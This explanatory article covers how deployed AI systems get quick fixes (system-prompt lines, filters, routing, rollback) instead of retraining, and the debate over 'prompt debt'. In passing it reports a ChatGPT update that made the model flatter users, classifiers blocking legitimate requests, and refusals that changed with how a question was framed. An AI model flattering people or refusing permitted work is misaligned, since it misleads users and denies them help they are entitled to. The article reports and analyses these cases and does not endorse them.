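# Quick fixes in deployed AI systems under deadline pressure

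## Where a deployed AI system can be changed, and how long each change takes

A deployed AI system is an AI model in everyday use and the software around it. When such a system misbehaves, its makers can retrain the model, which usually takes days or weeks, or change something around the model, which can take hours. A *quick fix*, also called a workaround or a hotfix, is a change that stops a fault soon without removing its cause. Quick fixes are most tempting when a fault appears shortly before a launch date or in the first days after it. Some practitioners regard them as the right first response to a fault that is already affecting the public. Others warn that they pile up and eventually create more work than they saved, and still others blame release schedules that leave no time for anything else.

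Most of these systems use a large language model, a program that produces text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Only a few companies, the AI laboratories, train large models from scratch, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Far more companies rent a model. Their software sends each question to the laboratory's computers through an API (application programming interface, a connection meant for programs rather than people) and receives an answer.

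Suppose a furniture shop runs its support assistant on a rented model. The shop cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 in March, but in June the assistant still tells customers they have 60 days. The old number may be in a help page the assistant searches, an instruction nobody updated, or the model's weights, if the lab's training text included old copies of the shop's website.

### Changing the model itself

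First-stage training, or pretraining, gives a model its general knowledge of language and the world. The model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from those before it, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Laboratories seldom publish how much time and computing this takes, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a fairly small model, with 32 billion weights, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. First-stage training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. The whole run, including post-training, took about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That sum excludes the team's earlier research on smaller models to work out the training recipe.

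Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final training runs of models it released. The research group Epoch AI calculates that a training run longer than about nine months is not worthwhile, because better chips and methods overtake it. The group expected training runs for the largest models to reach that limit around 2027.

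To correct the refund period at this stage, the laboratory would remove the shop's old web pages from its training text and train a new model, which no laboratory would do for one shop.

Post-training is the shorter stage that follows, and OpenAI makes its regular updates to ChatGPT's model then. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The laboratory first trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. Then the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative strength shapes the model's behaviour. Adding a signal to fix one fault can therefore weaken another signal's influence on a different behaviour.

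For the Olmo model, post-training took about nine days. At the same price per hour, nine days of the full cluster would cost about $440,000. The team trained four versions side by side for 36 hours to find a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), because theory gives little guidance on the choice, and spent another half-day evaluating them. A second step needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning, the step with the reward signals, took five days, and the team lost at least one of them to equipment faults. Promising a retrained model by a fixed date means assuming that none of this will go badly. OpenAI's pace at the time was slower, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

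*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, retrains its model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs its evaluations and, if it finds no serious regression, ships the result. Retraining is therefore slow at most companies because of their equipment and habits, and it doesn't have to be. But Cursor's method suits broad improvement better than correcting one wrong fact, because the signal is noisy, as Jackson and colleagues say, and needs large batches of data before any progress shows.

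A post-training fix for the refund fault would start with several hundred sample conversations in which the assistant gives the refund period as 30 days. Developers would train the model on them, then test whether its other answers had changed. They could not later remove that one change from the weights, so undoing it would mean restoring an earlier saved copy of the model.

### Changing what surrounds the model

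The system prompt is the standing instructions, written by the developer, that the model receives with every conversation. The shop could make a prompt-level fix by adding a line that says the refund period is 30 days and the assistant must not mention any other. The line takes minutes to write and perhaps some hours to test and ship, and the shop can undo the fix by deleting it. After an update made ChatGPT behave badly in April 2025, OpenAI changed its system prompt on the same Sunday night that it judged the update a failure. The model must process the added line with every request, which adds to response time. According to Red Hat, a business software company, cutting the average prompt from 500 tokens to 200 can shorten response times by 15 to 20 per cent in a busy application.

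A change to a system prompt affects only the product that uses that prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the API. If Anthropic corrected a habit of Claude's by changing that prompt, the furniture shop's assistant would still have the habit.

The harness is the software that supplies the model with its prompt, tools, memory and settings. One common setting is how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026 and restored it about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that this change did not affect API customers either. The harness also controls which documents the model can consult. Many support assistants use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of company documents and pastes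 the relevant passages into the prompt. If the shop's assistant has been retrieving an old help page, somebody can replace the page in ten minutes. That change is fast, but it does not count as a quick fix because it removes the cause of the problem.

Filters check text on its way into or out of the model. The simplest is a list of forbidden words. The shop could replace every outgoing answer that has "refund" close to "60 days" with a link to the current policy, but that would also replace a correct answer about refunds on a mattress with a 60-day trial. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, are more capable but still make this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never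 typed can trigger a block. Anthropic says it is still working to block fewer legitimate requests.

Routing sends a request to a different model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a cybersecurity request made to Claude Opus 5 as risky, the company's apps pass the request to the older, less capable Opus 4.8, tell the user, and stay with Opus 4.8 for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons at greater length, whichever model the user had picked. The shop could route refund questions to another rented model that gives the right period, or to a clerk.

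Rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model or product. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its April 2025 update across ChatGPT because it wanted to keep the service stable. A rollback also removes the newer version's improvements, and it fixes only faults that came with an update. It will correct the shop's assistant if the "60 days" answer first appeared with last week's model change, but not if the assistant has given that answer since last year, when the policy was different and the answer was right. In that case, every earlier version gives the same answer.

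The table gives usual values. Companies rarely publish times for filters and routing, so those entries are rough.

| Place | What changes | Who can change it | Time and cost | Users it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage training | All the weights | Laboratory | Weeks to months; millions of dollars or more | Everyone on the new model | Return to the old model |
| Post-training | The weights, in smaller steps | Laboratory; companies with their own copy of a model; a few renters | Days to weeks (hours at Cursor); up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a mid-sized model | Everyone on the new version | Return to saved weights |
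| System prompt | Standing instructions | Whoever runs the product | Hours; slightly longer requests | Users of that product | Delete the line |
| Harness settings | Documents, tools, memory, reasoning time | Whoever runs the product | Minutes to days | Users of that product | Restore the setting |
| Filters | Which text gets through | Laboratory and renter, each for its own | Hours for a word list; longer for a classifier | Users whose text sets it off | Switch it off |
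| Routing | Which model answers | Laboratory and renter, each for its own | Hours to days; the second model's price | Users whose requests the router picks out | Restore the old route |
| Rollback | The version in use | Whoever still has the old version | About a day for ChatGPT | Everyone on the faulty version | Release the newer version again |

### What a laboratory can change and a customer cannot

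A laboratory can make changes at all seven places. For most faults, the shop can only rewrite its own prompt, adjust its own harness, add filters or choose among the models on offer. What it can change through its prompt is also limited. OpenAI gives each instruction to its models a level of authority, and neither developers nor users can override the hard rules at the top. Those rules don't affect a refund period, but they might prevent a pharmacy from making its assistant less cautious about medicines, however it words the prompt.

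Customers have been able to change a model's weights only by paying the laboratory to train a private version on their examples, a service known as fine-tuning. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its published timetable, organisations new to the service have been unable to train models since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to do so from 6 January 2027. Versions they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. In November 2025, Red Hat advised businesses to start with the prompt and turn to retrieval or fine-tuning afterwards.

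Retirement also limits rollback, because a customer can return to an older model only while the laboratory still offers it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews. The notice can be shorter than the general rule suggests. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027. That deadline gives a company that built on either model three months to move its assistant to a different one and find out which of its old prompt lines still work there.

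Some companies are between the two positions. A few laboratories publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough computing power can train those models further. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 this way, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Cursor can therefore change the weights whenever it likes, and it didn't have to pay for the first stage of training.

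### How a new version reaches users

In May 2025, OpenAI described how it updates ChatGPT, in one of the fuller accounts a laboratory has given. Engineers try many small adjustments to post-training separately, then combine them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through repeatable tests, called evaluations, of its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Expert testers also talk with it and form an impression, a step informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can stop the launch; in 2025 they dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. If the results look good, OpenAI launches the candidate.

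A launch date puts the most pressure on the later steps, because training cannot go much faster and any delay there leaves less time for testing. If an evaluation then exposes a fault, the team has to do another round of post-training and repeat all the tests. On Olmo's timings, a team that finds a fault two weeks before launch has time for one nine-day round and five days of testing, but not for a second attempt, whereas adding a line to the system prompt takes an afternoon. A manager facing a deadline can also overrule expert testers, since an uneasy impression is easier to dismiss than a failed test. The team can end an A/B test early, but a short trial with few users will miss rare faults.

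Work on the harness happens during the same busy weeks. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, because each model behaves a little differently. The weights are presumably close to final by then, so the prompt and the settings are the natural places to fix any problems.

The shop also has a release process, though a simpler one. It might run fifty common questions through the assistant, have two employees try to confuse it, and show it to one visitor in twenty before everyone else. If the shop discovers the refund fault on the Wednesday before a Friday sale, it will add the line to the prompt and may well skip the fifty-question test.

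### Technical debt

On that Wednesday, the shop takes on what software engineers call technical debt, the extra work created later by a shortcut taken to deliver software sooner. The metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who wrote that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt" in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a program for managing investments. He argued that a little debt speeds development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. If they do not, all the time they later spend working around the imperfect code is interest, and enough of it can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

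Cunningham was defending borrowing. The alternative at the time was to plan a program in every detail before writing any of it, which he compared to paying the full price in advance. He thought borrowing was better for a market where customers' demands kept changing. He was also describing first attempts, code that was immature because the programmers were still learning what the program had to do. Engineers have since extended the term to shortcuts taken knowingly, and some now speak of prompt debt when the shortcuts are lines in a prompt.

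The shop's quick fixes are the line about 30 days and, if it added them, the filter and the routing rule. When the shop extends refunds to 45 days for the holidays in November, somebody has to remember to update each one. The shop can avoid this by finding out where the 60 came from, correcting it there, and deleting the quick fixes.

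## The view that a quick fix is the right first response

People who defend quick fixes start from the harm to current users. If a retrained model is a month away, users will keep getting bad answers until then, but a new line in the system prompt may stop most of them by tomorrow. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher who shapes Claude's character and helps write its system prompts, made this case in a November 2024 interview in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. She said that the system prompt takes little effort to revise, and described patching a fault there as a "less robust but faster way of just solving problems".

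Askell's example was Claude's habit, picked up in training, of opening nearly every answer with "Certainly". She wrote a line against it in the system prompt. The July 2024 version, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, also forbade "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!", then mentioned "Certainly" a second time. Askell listed the other words because Claude would otherwise have replaced one affirmation with another. Anthropic later improved the training to eliminate the habit, then removed the line.

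Askell did not expect the line to work every time, and an occasional "Sure" didn't bother her. She worded such lines in absolute terms, sometimes with NEVER in capitals, hoping that Claude would disobey them a couple of per cent of the time rather than 20 or 30 per cent. Those figures were her rough impressions, and it would take experiments to find out how reliably models obey such lines.

A prompt line is also easy to remove, and it avoids the side effects that a new reward signal can have and that a hurried team may miss. OpenAI used one as its first response in April 2025, before it had finished rolling back its faulty ChatGPT update.

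Retraining is not a realistic first response to some errors. A model whose training text ends in October 2024 cannot know who became president of the United States in January 2025, but one sentence in the prompt supplies the fact. The developer Flavio found in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* that the prompt for Claude Opus 5 covers several events after the model's training text ends in May 2026, including Anthropic's release of two newer models.

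### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Askell pointed out in the interview that a laboratory can train any behaviour a system prompt produces into the model. Researchers call this context distillation. *SkillCore* (2026) credits the idea to three earlier papers, the first of them by Askell and colleagues in 2021.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that the method uses one model in two roles. The "teacher" receives the prompt and the user's message, while the "student" receives only the message. Training adjusts the student's weights until it answers as the teacher does. For example, when a user asks for help with a cover letter, the model might give "Certainly" a 40 per cent chance of being the first word without the prompt's line against it, but only 2 per cent with that line. Training lowers the student's probability from 40 per cent towards 2 per cent, then does the same for thousands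 of other messages. The teacher supplies the example answers, so nobody has to write them by hand.

In the version in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student first writes a whole answer without the prompt. At each token of that answer, the training software measures how far the student's next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's. It uses the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher gives low probability. The software then changes the student's weights to reduce the sum of these differences. Because the student wrote the answer, the corrections apply to mistakes it actually makes.

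Plain distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's failures too, so if the line works on 80 per cent of messages, the student will behave well on about 80 per cent of them. To do better, the developers have to discard the teacher's failures before training or add a reward signal that targets the fault.

They should also take the line out afterwards. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested models that had learned to do without some piece of context, such as a system prompt or a worked chain of reasoning. It found that putting the context back made the model less accurate in most settings, and sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

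### Lines that disappeared from Claude's prompts

It is harder for outsiders to tell how often a laboratory follows a prompt line with training. Anthropic publishes most of the system prompt for its Claude apps, and users have gotten Claude to reveal much of the rest, so anyone can compare versions. In June 2025 Drew Breunig, who writes about building software with AI, compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.

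Breunig had already picked out several lines in the Claude 3.7 prompt that looked like hotfixes. One had Claude number the letters in a word before counting them, because chatbots were notorious for miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Another had it repeat every condition of a classic puzzle before answering, since models often missed a small change to a familiar riddle. Two others discouraged hackneyed imagery in poems and stated that Donald Trump was president.

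According to Breunig, the Claude 4 prompt contained none of these hotfixes, yet Claude 4 still counted the Rs correctly. He thought Anthropic was "almost certainly" handling the old faults in post-training. A new line barred Claude from opening an answer by praising the user's question. Breunig linked it to the update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users about a month earlier, too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against the same fault. The new prompt also had Claude refuse more kinds of work on malicious code, search the web immediately for current information where Claude 3.7 would have offered to, and keep variable names short. Those additions look more like policy and product design decisions than repairs.

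This sequence fits Askell's account, but Breunig inferred the training from the missing lines and one correct answer. Anthropic did not explain the deletions. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 for two of the old faults. It counted the Rs correctly both in the Claude app and through the API, where the app's prompt does not apply, so the improvement was in the model. It failed an altered riddle which states that the surgeon is the boy's father, answering that the boy must have two fathers. Restoring the old prompt line about puzzles didn't help. Anthropic had therefore deleted that line while the fault remained, possibly because the line had stopped working. Even the counting may have improved only because Claude 4 was more capable in general, without training aimed at letters.

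The Claude 4 prompt that Willison quoted still contained at least one hotfix, the sentence about Trump. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) found that the sentence was still in the Opus 4.6 prompt that February but was gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April. The reason for the deletion is fairly clear, since Opus 4.7's reliable knowledge extended to January 2026. By then the temporary line had lasted at least eleven months.

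The prompt for Opus 4.7 also dropped a line against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably, in Willison's view, because the new model no longer had the habit. Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that by September the same line was in the prompt for another model, Fable 5.1. This gives some support to the case for quick fixes. If each new model has its own habits, a laboratory will always need a fast way to correct them after training, and a lasting fix in one model may not carry over to the next.

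Claude Code's own prompt has also shrunk. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 26 lines removed and 7 added when the product moved to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later made the largest cut, deleting more than 80 per cent of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. One old rule was that Claude should write no code comments by default, because older models' comments were often wrong. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. The company says such rules were once needed and that newer models have better judgement. This supports the idea that prompt lines can be temporary, although coding evaluations would not catch every old fault that returned after the lines were deleted.

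OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company used both a quick fix and a correction to training. Its models had come to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The company removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added a line against goblins to the system prompt of Codex, its programming assistant. Retraining GPT-5.5 from the beginning would have been out of proportion to the problem, and the correction for later models was already in place.

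### Writing the tests before the prompt

A fast fix is of little use if it doesn't work or if it breaks something else. In a December 2024 post that Willison reproduced, Askell suggested that developers avoid both problems by writing the tests first and then looking for a prompt that passes them. Programmers call this test-driven development.

For the furniture shop whose assistant gives the wrong refund period, the developers would first collect messages on which the assistant fails, perhaps twenty ways of asking how long a customer has to return a sofa. They would then try different wordings of the new line until the assistant answered all twenty correctly. Next they would look for messages to which it misapplies the line. A customer might ask about the 60-day trial on a mattress and be told that it lasts 30 days, because the line forbids any other number. The developers would reword the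 line, add the mattress question to the tests and repeat the process.

All this might take an afternoon, and the tests remain useful long after the developers add the line. When a new model arrives, they can run the same questions with and without the line, and delete it if the assistant passes without it. They can also use messages from the tests for context distillation, as long as they hold some back to check the result. A team that writes the line first and tests it casually won't be able to tell a year later whether it still helps.

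### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how many bad answers a quick fix can prevent. Suppose a fault causes 10,000 bad answers a day. A new line in the prompt takes one day to write, test and ship, and removes 80 per cent of them, which leaves 2,000 a day. Retraining takes 30 days and removes 98 per cent, which leaves 200 a day. The table gives the number of bad answers over the first 90 days.

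| Response | Day 1 | Days 2 to 30 | Days 31 to 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 10,000 | 290,000 | 12,000 | 312,000 |
| Prompt line alone | 10,000 | 58,000 | 120,000 | 188,000 |
| Prompt line, then retraining | 10,000 | 58,000 | 12,000 | 80,000 |

Retraining alone does worst because 300,000 of its bad answers occur before the new model is ready. Adding the line first leaves about a quarter as many. Even if the line removed only 30 per cent of the bad answers, using it before retraining would bring the total down from 312,000 to 225,000.

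The line can also do harm. If it spoiled 500 good answers a day, the day-90 total for using both would rise to 94,500 if the company deleted the line when the retrained model arrived, and to 124,500 if the company left it in. The totals also count all bad answers as equally serious. If the fault gave people dangerous doses of a medicine, 2,000 bad answers a day would be intolerable, and the right first response would be to roll back the update or switch the feature off.

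A more awkward possibility is that the retraining never happens because of the prompt line. Complaints fall by 80 per cent on the second day, and a manager with a crowded training schedule may well decide that the rest can wait. By day 30, the prompt line alone has prevented 232,000 more bad answers than retraining alone. That lead then shrinks by 1,800 a day, so the prompt line becomes the worse choice around day 159. The weaker line, which removes 30 per cent of bad answers, becomes the worse choice around day 43.

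Postponing the retraining does much less damage than cancelling it. On the original figures, the company could delay retraining from day 30 to day 90, or even day 150, and still end up with fewer bad answers than if it had never written the line in the prompt. It does have to retrain eventually, and the date matters more to API customers than these totals suggest. The prompt in the company's own apps doesn't help them, so they would keep getting the fault at its full rate until the new weights arrived.

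Companies that rent a model can also follow a quick fix with a lasting one, as the furniture shop would by correcting its old help page. The case for acting quickly therefore depends on someone still being responsible for removing the cause after the complaints die down. Anthropic later corrected the training that had taught Claude to say "Certainly". If it had only added the prompt line, its API customers would have kept seeing the word at the start of nearly every answer.

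## The view that quick fixes accumulate as debt

Adding one line about refunds to the prompt of the furniture shop's assistant does little harm, but by the end of the year the developers may have added thirty more, each in response to a different complaint. Drew Breunig, who noticed in 2025 that old hotfixes were disappearing from Claude's prompt, argues in *The Problem is Prompt Debt* (2026) that such lines can together slow product development drastically.

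The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recounts an example Breunig invented for a talk. A developer takes ten seconds to write a prompt that sorts support tickets into billing, technical, account, refunds or other. A few weeks later, the developer has added in capitals that refund requests are not billing, repeated the point in different words, and ended with a plea to avoid this common mistake.

A new line can cause trouble by changing how the model treats an old one. Suppose the shop's developers tell the assistant to keep its answers under fifty words, and it then stops reminding customers to keep the packaging, as an earlier line had asked. Thirty lines make 435 possible pairs, and the next line adds thirty more. In most pairs, the two lines will never interfere with each other, but nobody can tell which ones will by reading them, so the developers have to retest old behaviour after every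 addition. Breunig says teams end up afraid to change the prompt.

In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 open-source projects on GitHub, up to August 2024, and looked for outright contradictions. A language model flagged 205 changes that might have made a prompt inconsistent, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 of them. In one case, a developer cut the amount of code the model should write at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left in a closing instruction to generate the next 400.

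Fifteen contradictions is only about 1 per cent of the changes. But lines in a prompt can interfere without contradicting each other, and the researchers could seldom test for that because only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes had test cases or sample inputs that let them compare the model's answers before and after a change.

The prompts mostly grew. For instructions and constraints, the part of a prompt where a quick fix would normally go, additions outnumbered removals by almost four to one. Much of that growth probably came from new features. The researchers attributed about 60 per cent of the updates to feature work and 19 per cent to bug fixes, though their sorting method is right only about half the time.

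The next problem Breunig describes affects colleagues. Whoever wrote the thirty lines may remember the reason for each, but a new employee doesn't know why the prompt contains capitals, threats and odd exceptions, and leaves them all alone because the assistant seems to work. Some teams divide the prompt into templates that their software assembles for each request, but the templates then accumulate conditions too. Written records seldom help. Tafreshipour and colleagues checked 931 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, and found that only 204 mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts".

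The last drawback in Breunig's argument is dependence on one model. Developers write each line of a prompt to suit the behavior of the model they are using, so a prompt full of fixes for GPT-4o may fail in new ways on its successor. The company then stays with the old model and gives up cheaper, faster or better ones.

### Fighting the weights

Some of these lines are long and repetitive because they oppose something the model learned in training. Breunig calls this "fighting the weights". In his example, ChatGPT's image generator created a picture and then sent the language model instructions that told it eight times not to reply. OpenAI had trained the model to keep a conversation going, so telling it once was evidently not enough. Conffab's *Don't Fight the Weights* lists repeating an instruction several times and typing in capitals as two of Breunig's warning signs.

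Breunig found the same pattern in the prompts of coding assistants. Claude Code's prompt told the Opus model seven times to request several tools in one response. O'Reilly reports that Breunig and Srihari Sriraman analysed six such prompts and saw warnings escalate from IMPORTANT to CRITICAL to MANDATORY, and finally to a threatened penalty of a hundred million dollars. The leaked prompt for Anthropic's Fable model repeats one rule, about quoting copyrighted text, six times by Breunig's count and at least seven by O'Reilly's.

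These examples show that even the laboratories struggle to override their own training with a prompt, but not that ChatGPT needed all eight copies of the instruction. Finding that out would take an ablation, in which the developers remove one copy at a time and measure the effect, and Breunig cites none. A laboratory might also repeat a copyright rule simply as a precaution against lawsuits.

Breunig cites two experiments to explain why the effect of adding a line to a system prompt is hard to predict. In the first, researchers asked Claude Opus a medical question ten times in a patient's words and ten times in a doctor's, with identical clinical facts. The model declined every time for the patient and answered every time for the doctor. This is weak evidence about wording, since the asker's profession is itself relevant. The second experiment is better evidence. Li, Chen and Saphra found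 that telling a model which American football team the user supports changed how often it refused sensitive requests. But both experiments varied what the user said, and neither measured how adding a line to a system prompt changes the effect of the lines already there.

### The same argument about earlier machine learning

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues applied Cunningham's metaphor of debt to the prediction systems they maintained at Google. Such a system takes a set of inputs, called features, and learns how much weight to give each one. Changing, adding or removing one feature may change the best weights for all the others. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to training settings and data selection.

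A model that predicts house prices from floor area and the number of rooms splits the weight between the two features, because larger houses have more rooms. When engineers add the number of bathrooms and retrain the model, some of that weight shifts to the new feature, so a later error in the room count affects the predictions differently. The parallel with prompts is inexact, because adding a line to a prompt does not change a language model's weights. But the model still processes that line together with all its other inputs.

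A closer parallel is what Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade. Engineers have a model that is nearly right for a new task, so they train a small second model to correct its output. Suppose the first model predicts delivery times that are two days too long, and the second subtracts two days. If somebody later repairs the first model, customers will get delivery dates that are two days too early. Improving one part has made the whole system worse, and after several layers of correction nobody can safely improve any part.

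Prompt lines can do the same. An instruction to explain at length, written for a model whose answers were too short, will make answers too long in a successor that already writes more. Breunig cites Anthropic's warning, in its guidance for Fable, that skills (reusable sets of instructions) written for earlier models can make the new model's output worse.

Sculley and colleagues also described the dependence on one supplier that worries Breunig. Teams that use a ready-made machine-learning package write large amounts of "glue code" to get data in and out of it, which ties their system to the package's peculiarities until testing an alternative takes too much work. They proposed putting a common interface between the package and the rest of the system. They also warned about forgotten code, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete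 experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

The paper is based on its authors' experience and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. It also says that there are often sound strategic reasons to take on technical debt, as long as someone keeps reducing it.

### Counting the shortcuts that developers admit to

Researchers have tried to measure technical debt by counting code comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut. Programmers often leave such comments, marked TODO, FIXME or HACK, and the shortcuts they describe are usually called self-admitted technical debt.

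Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched the comments in a collection of Python files compiled in January 2024. The files used models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Cohere, or used LangChain, a toolkit for building on such models. Removing duplicates and other noise left 340,840 comments. A detection program and a keyword search identified 6,042 (1.8 per cent) in which developers admitted debt. Two people then classified a sample of 998 by hand.

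Of the 998 comments admitting debt, 66 (6.6 per cent) concerned prompts, 45 model settings such as the randomness of answers, 43 toolkits such as LangChain, 21 the cost of using a model, and 6 missing training or examples. These five kinds total 181, so more than four-fifths of the admitted debt was not specific to language models.

Even the 66 comments about prompts do not match Breunig's description very well. The most common complaint was that a developer had written something into a prompt that should be adjustable. One note, for example, was a reminder to fill in a city's name automatically. Other complaints were that a prompt was too long or did not specify the format of the answer. The published examples are mostly notes about unfinished work, and none describes a pile of warnings that nobody dares to edit. However, programmers wrote these comments when prompting was new, and many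 prompts had not yet had time to accumulate fixes.

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) examines how long the debt lasts, which Aljohani and Do did not measure. It covers 477 open-source Python projects, of which a third involved large language models (LLMs), a third involved other machine learning, and a third were ordinary software. The researchers traced more than five million additions and removals of comments through the projects' histories. They estimated how long debt lasts using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can include comments still present when the study ended.

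| Measure | LLM projects | Other machine learning | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of current comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time from a project's start to its first admitted debt | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time before removal | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share removed by the end of the study | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share removed, counting only the first in each file | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

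On these figures, debt is about as common in LLM projects as in other machine-learning projects. It typically lasts a year and a half, which is longer than in other machine-learning projects but shorter than in ordinary software. Its lower removal rate may only reflect the age of the LLM projects, which date from after November 2022, so their developers have had less time to remove it. The last row is the best evidence for the debt view. Programmers eventually removed about half of all admitted debt, but hardly ever the first piece in a file, perhaps because they had built so much on top of it.

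Selvanayagam and colleagues also sorted 143 comments from the LLM projects by type. They defined three new types, which together made up 22.4 per cent of the comments. The largest, at 11.2 per cent, was code that had to wait until somebody else updated a library. Workarounds for missing or faulty parts of a model's supporting software made up 6.3 per cent, including a hack that a programmer wrote because Claude 3 had no official tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Postponed work on speed made up the other 4.9 per cent. They did not give prompts a separate category.

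Citing the 553 days as the lifetime of a prompt fix therefore stretches the result. Of the 159 LLM projects, 101 were tools and infrastructure rather than applications for users. Nearly a quarter of the debt that the researchers assigned to a stage of development concerned pretraining, which the furniture shop will never do. The detector was also unreliable, since 44 per cent of the 377 finds that the researchers checked by hand were not debt. If that rate holds for all the LLM projects, about 2.2 per cent of comments admit debt, rather than 3.95 per cent.

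The age of the projects also has a large effect. In the machine-learning projects, the median time before a file acquired its first admitted debt was 10 days in a 2021 analysis and 441 days in this one, which sampled the same set of projects. The researchers think that the projects had matured and that developers had deleted or stabilised many of the early experimental files.

Both studies cover only open-source Python code, and most commercial prompts are private. They also miss any shortcut that nobody wrote down. They probably miss many in prompts, because the developers in Tafreshipour and colleagues' sample rarely mentioned a prompt change even in the note attached to it. A programmer can also delete a TODO comment without fixing the problem, or fix the problem and leave the comment in place.

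### Do companies stay on old models because of their prompts?

Breunig bases his claim about dependence on one model partly on usage figures from Datadog, which monitors other companies' software. GPT-4o was still the most common model in its customers' traffic in March 2026, nearly two years after its release and after OpenAI had retired it from ChatGPT. Breunig adds that several large providers told him models of that age could account for more than half of all calls. These figures show that many companies were using old models, but not why. A company may keep an old model because it is cheap enough, or because the product works and nobody has looked at it since.

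Breunig's other source is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. He writes that it found enterprises staying on older models because newer ones break their existing agents (systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps). The study draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot.

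The finding is narrower than Breunig's summary of it. Pan and colleagues report that "some teams" keep several models because their prompts, evaluations and surrounding software have become fitted to one model's behaviour, and an upgrade can break them. They cite one of the 20 teams, whose agent recommends actions to the engineers who keep a service running. Such teams run the old model alongside newer ones, which is a burden but doesn't mean they can't upgrade. Ten of the 20 teams said they were using what were then state-of-the-art models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The study does not report how many companies had put off an upgrade because of their prompts.

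It also contains contrary evidence. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training, and one reason teams gave for avoiding such training was that a company must pay to repeat it for each new model. By their account, changes made in a prompt carry over more easily. Many prompts were also too short to hold much debt, as 52 per cent of the deployed agents in the survey used prompts of fewer than 500 tokens. Very long prompts, some above 10,000 tokens, typically belonged to agents that deal with outside customers and need many safeguards.

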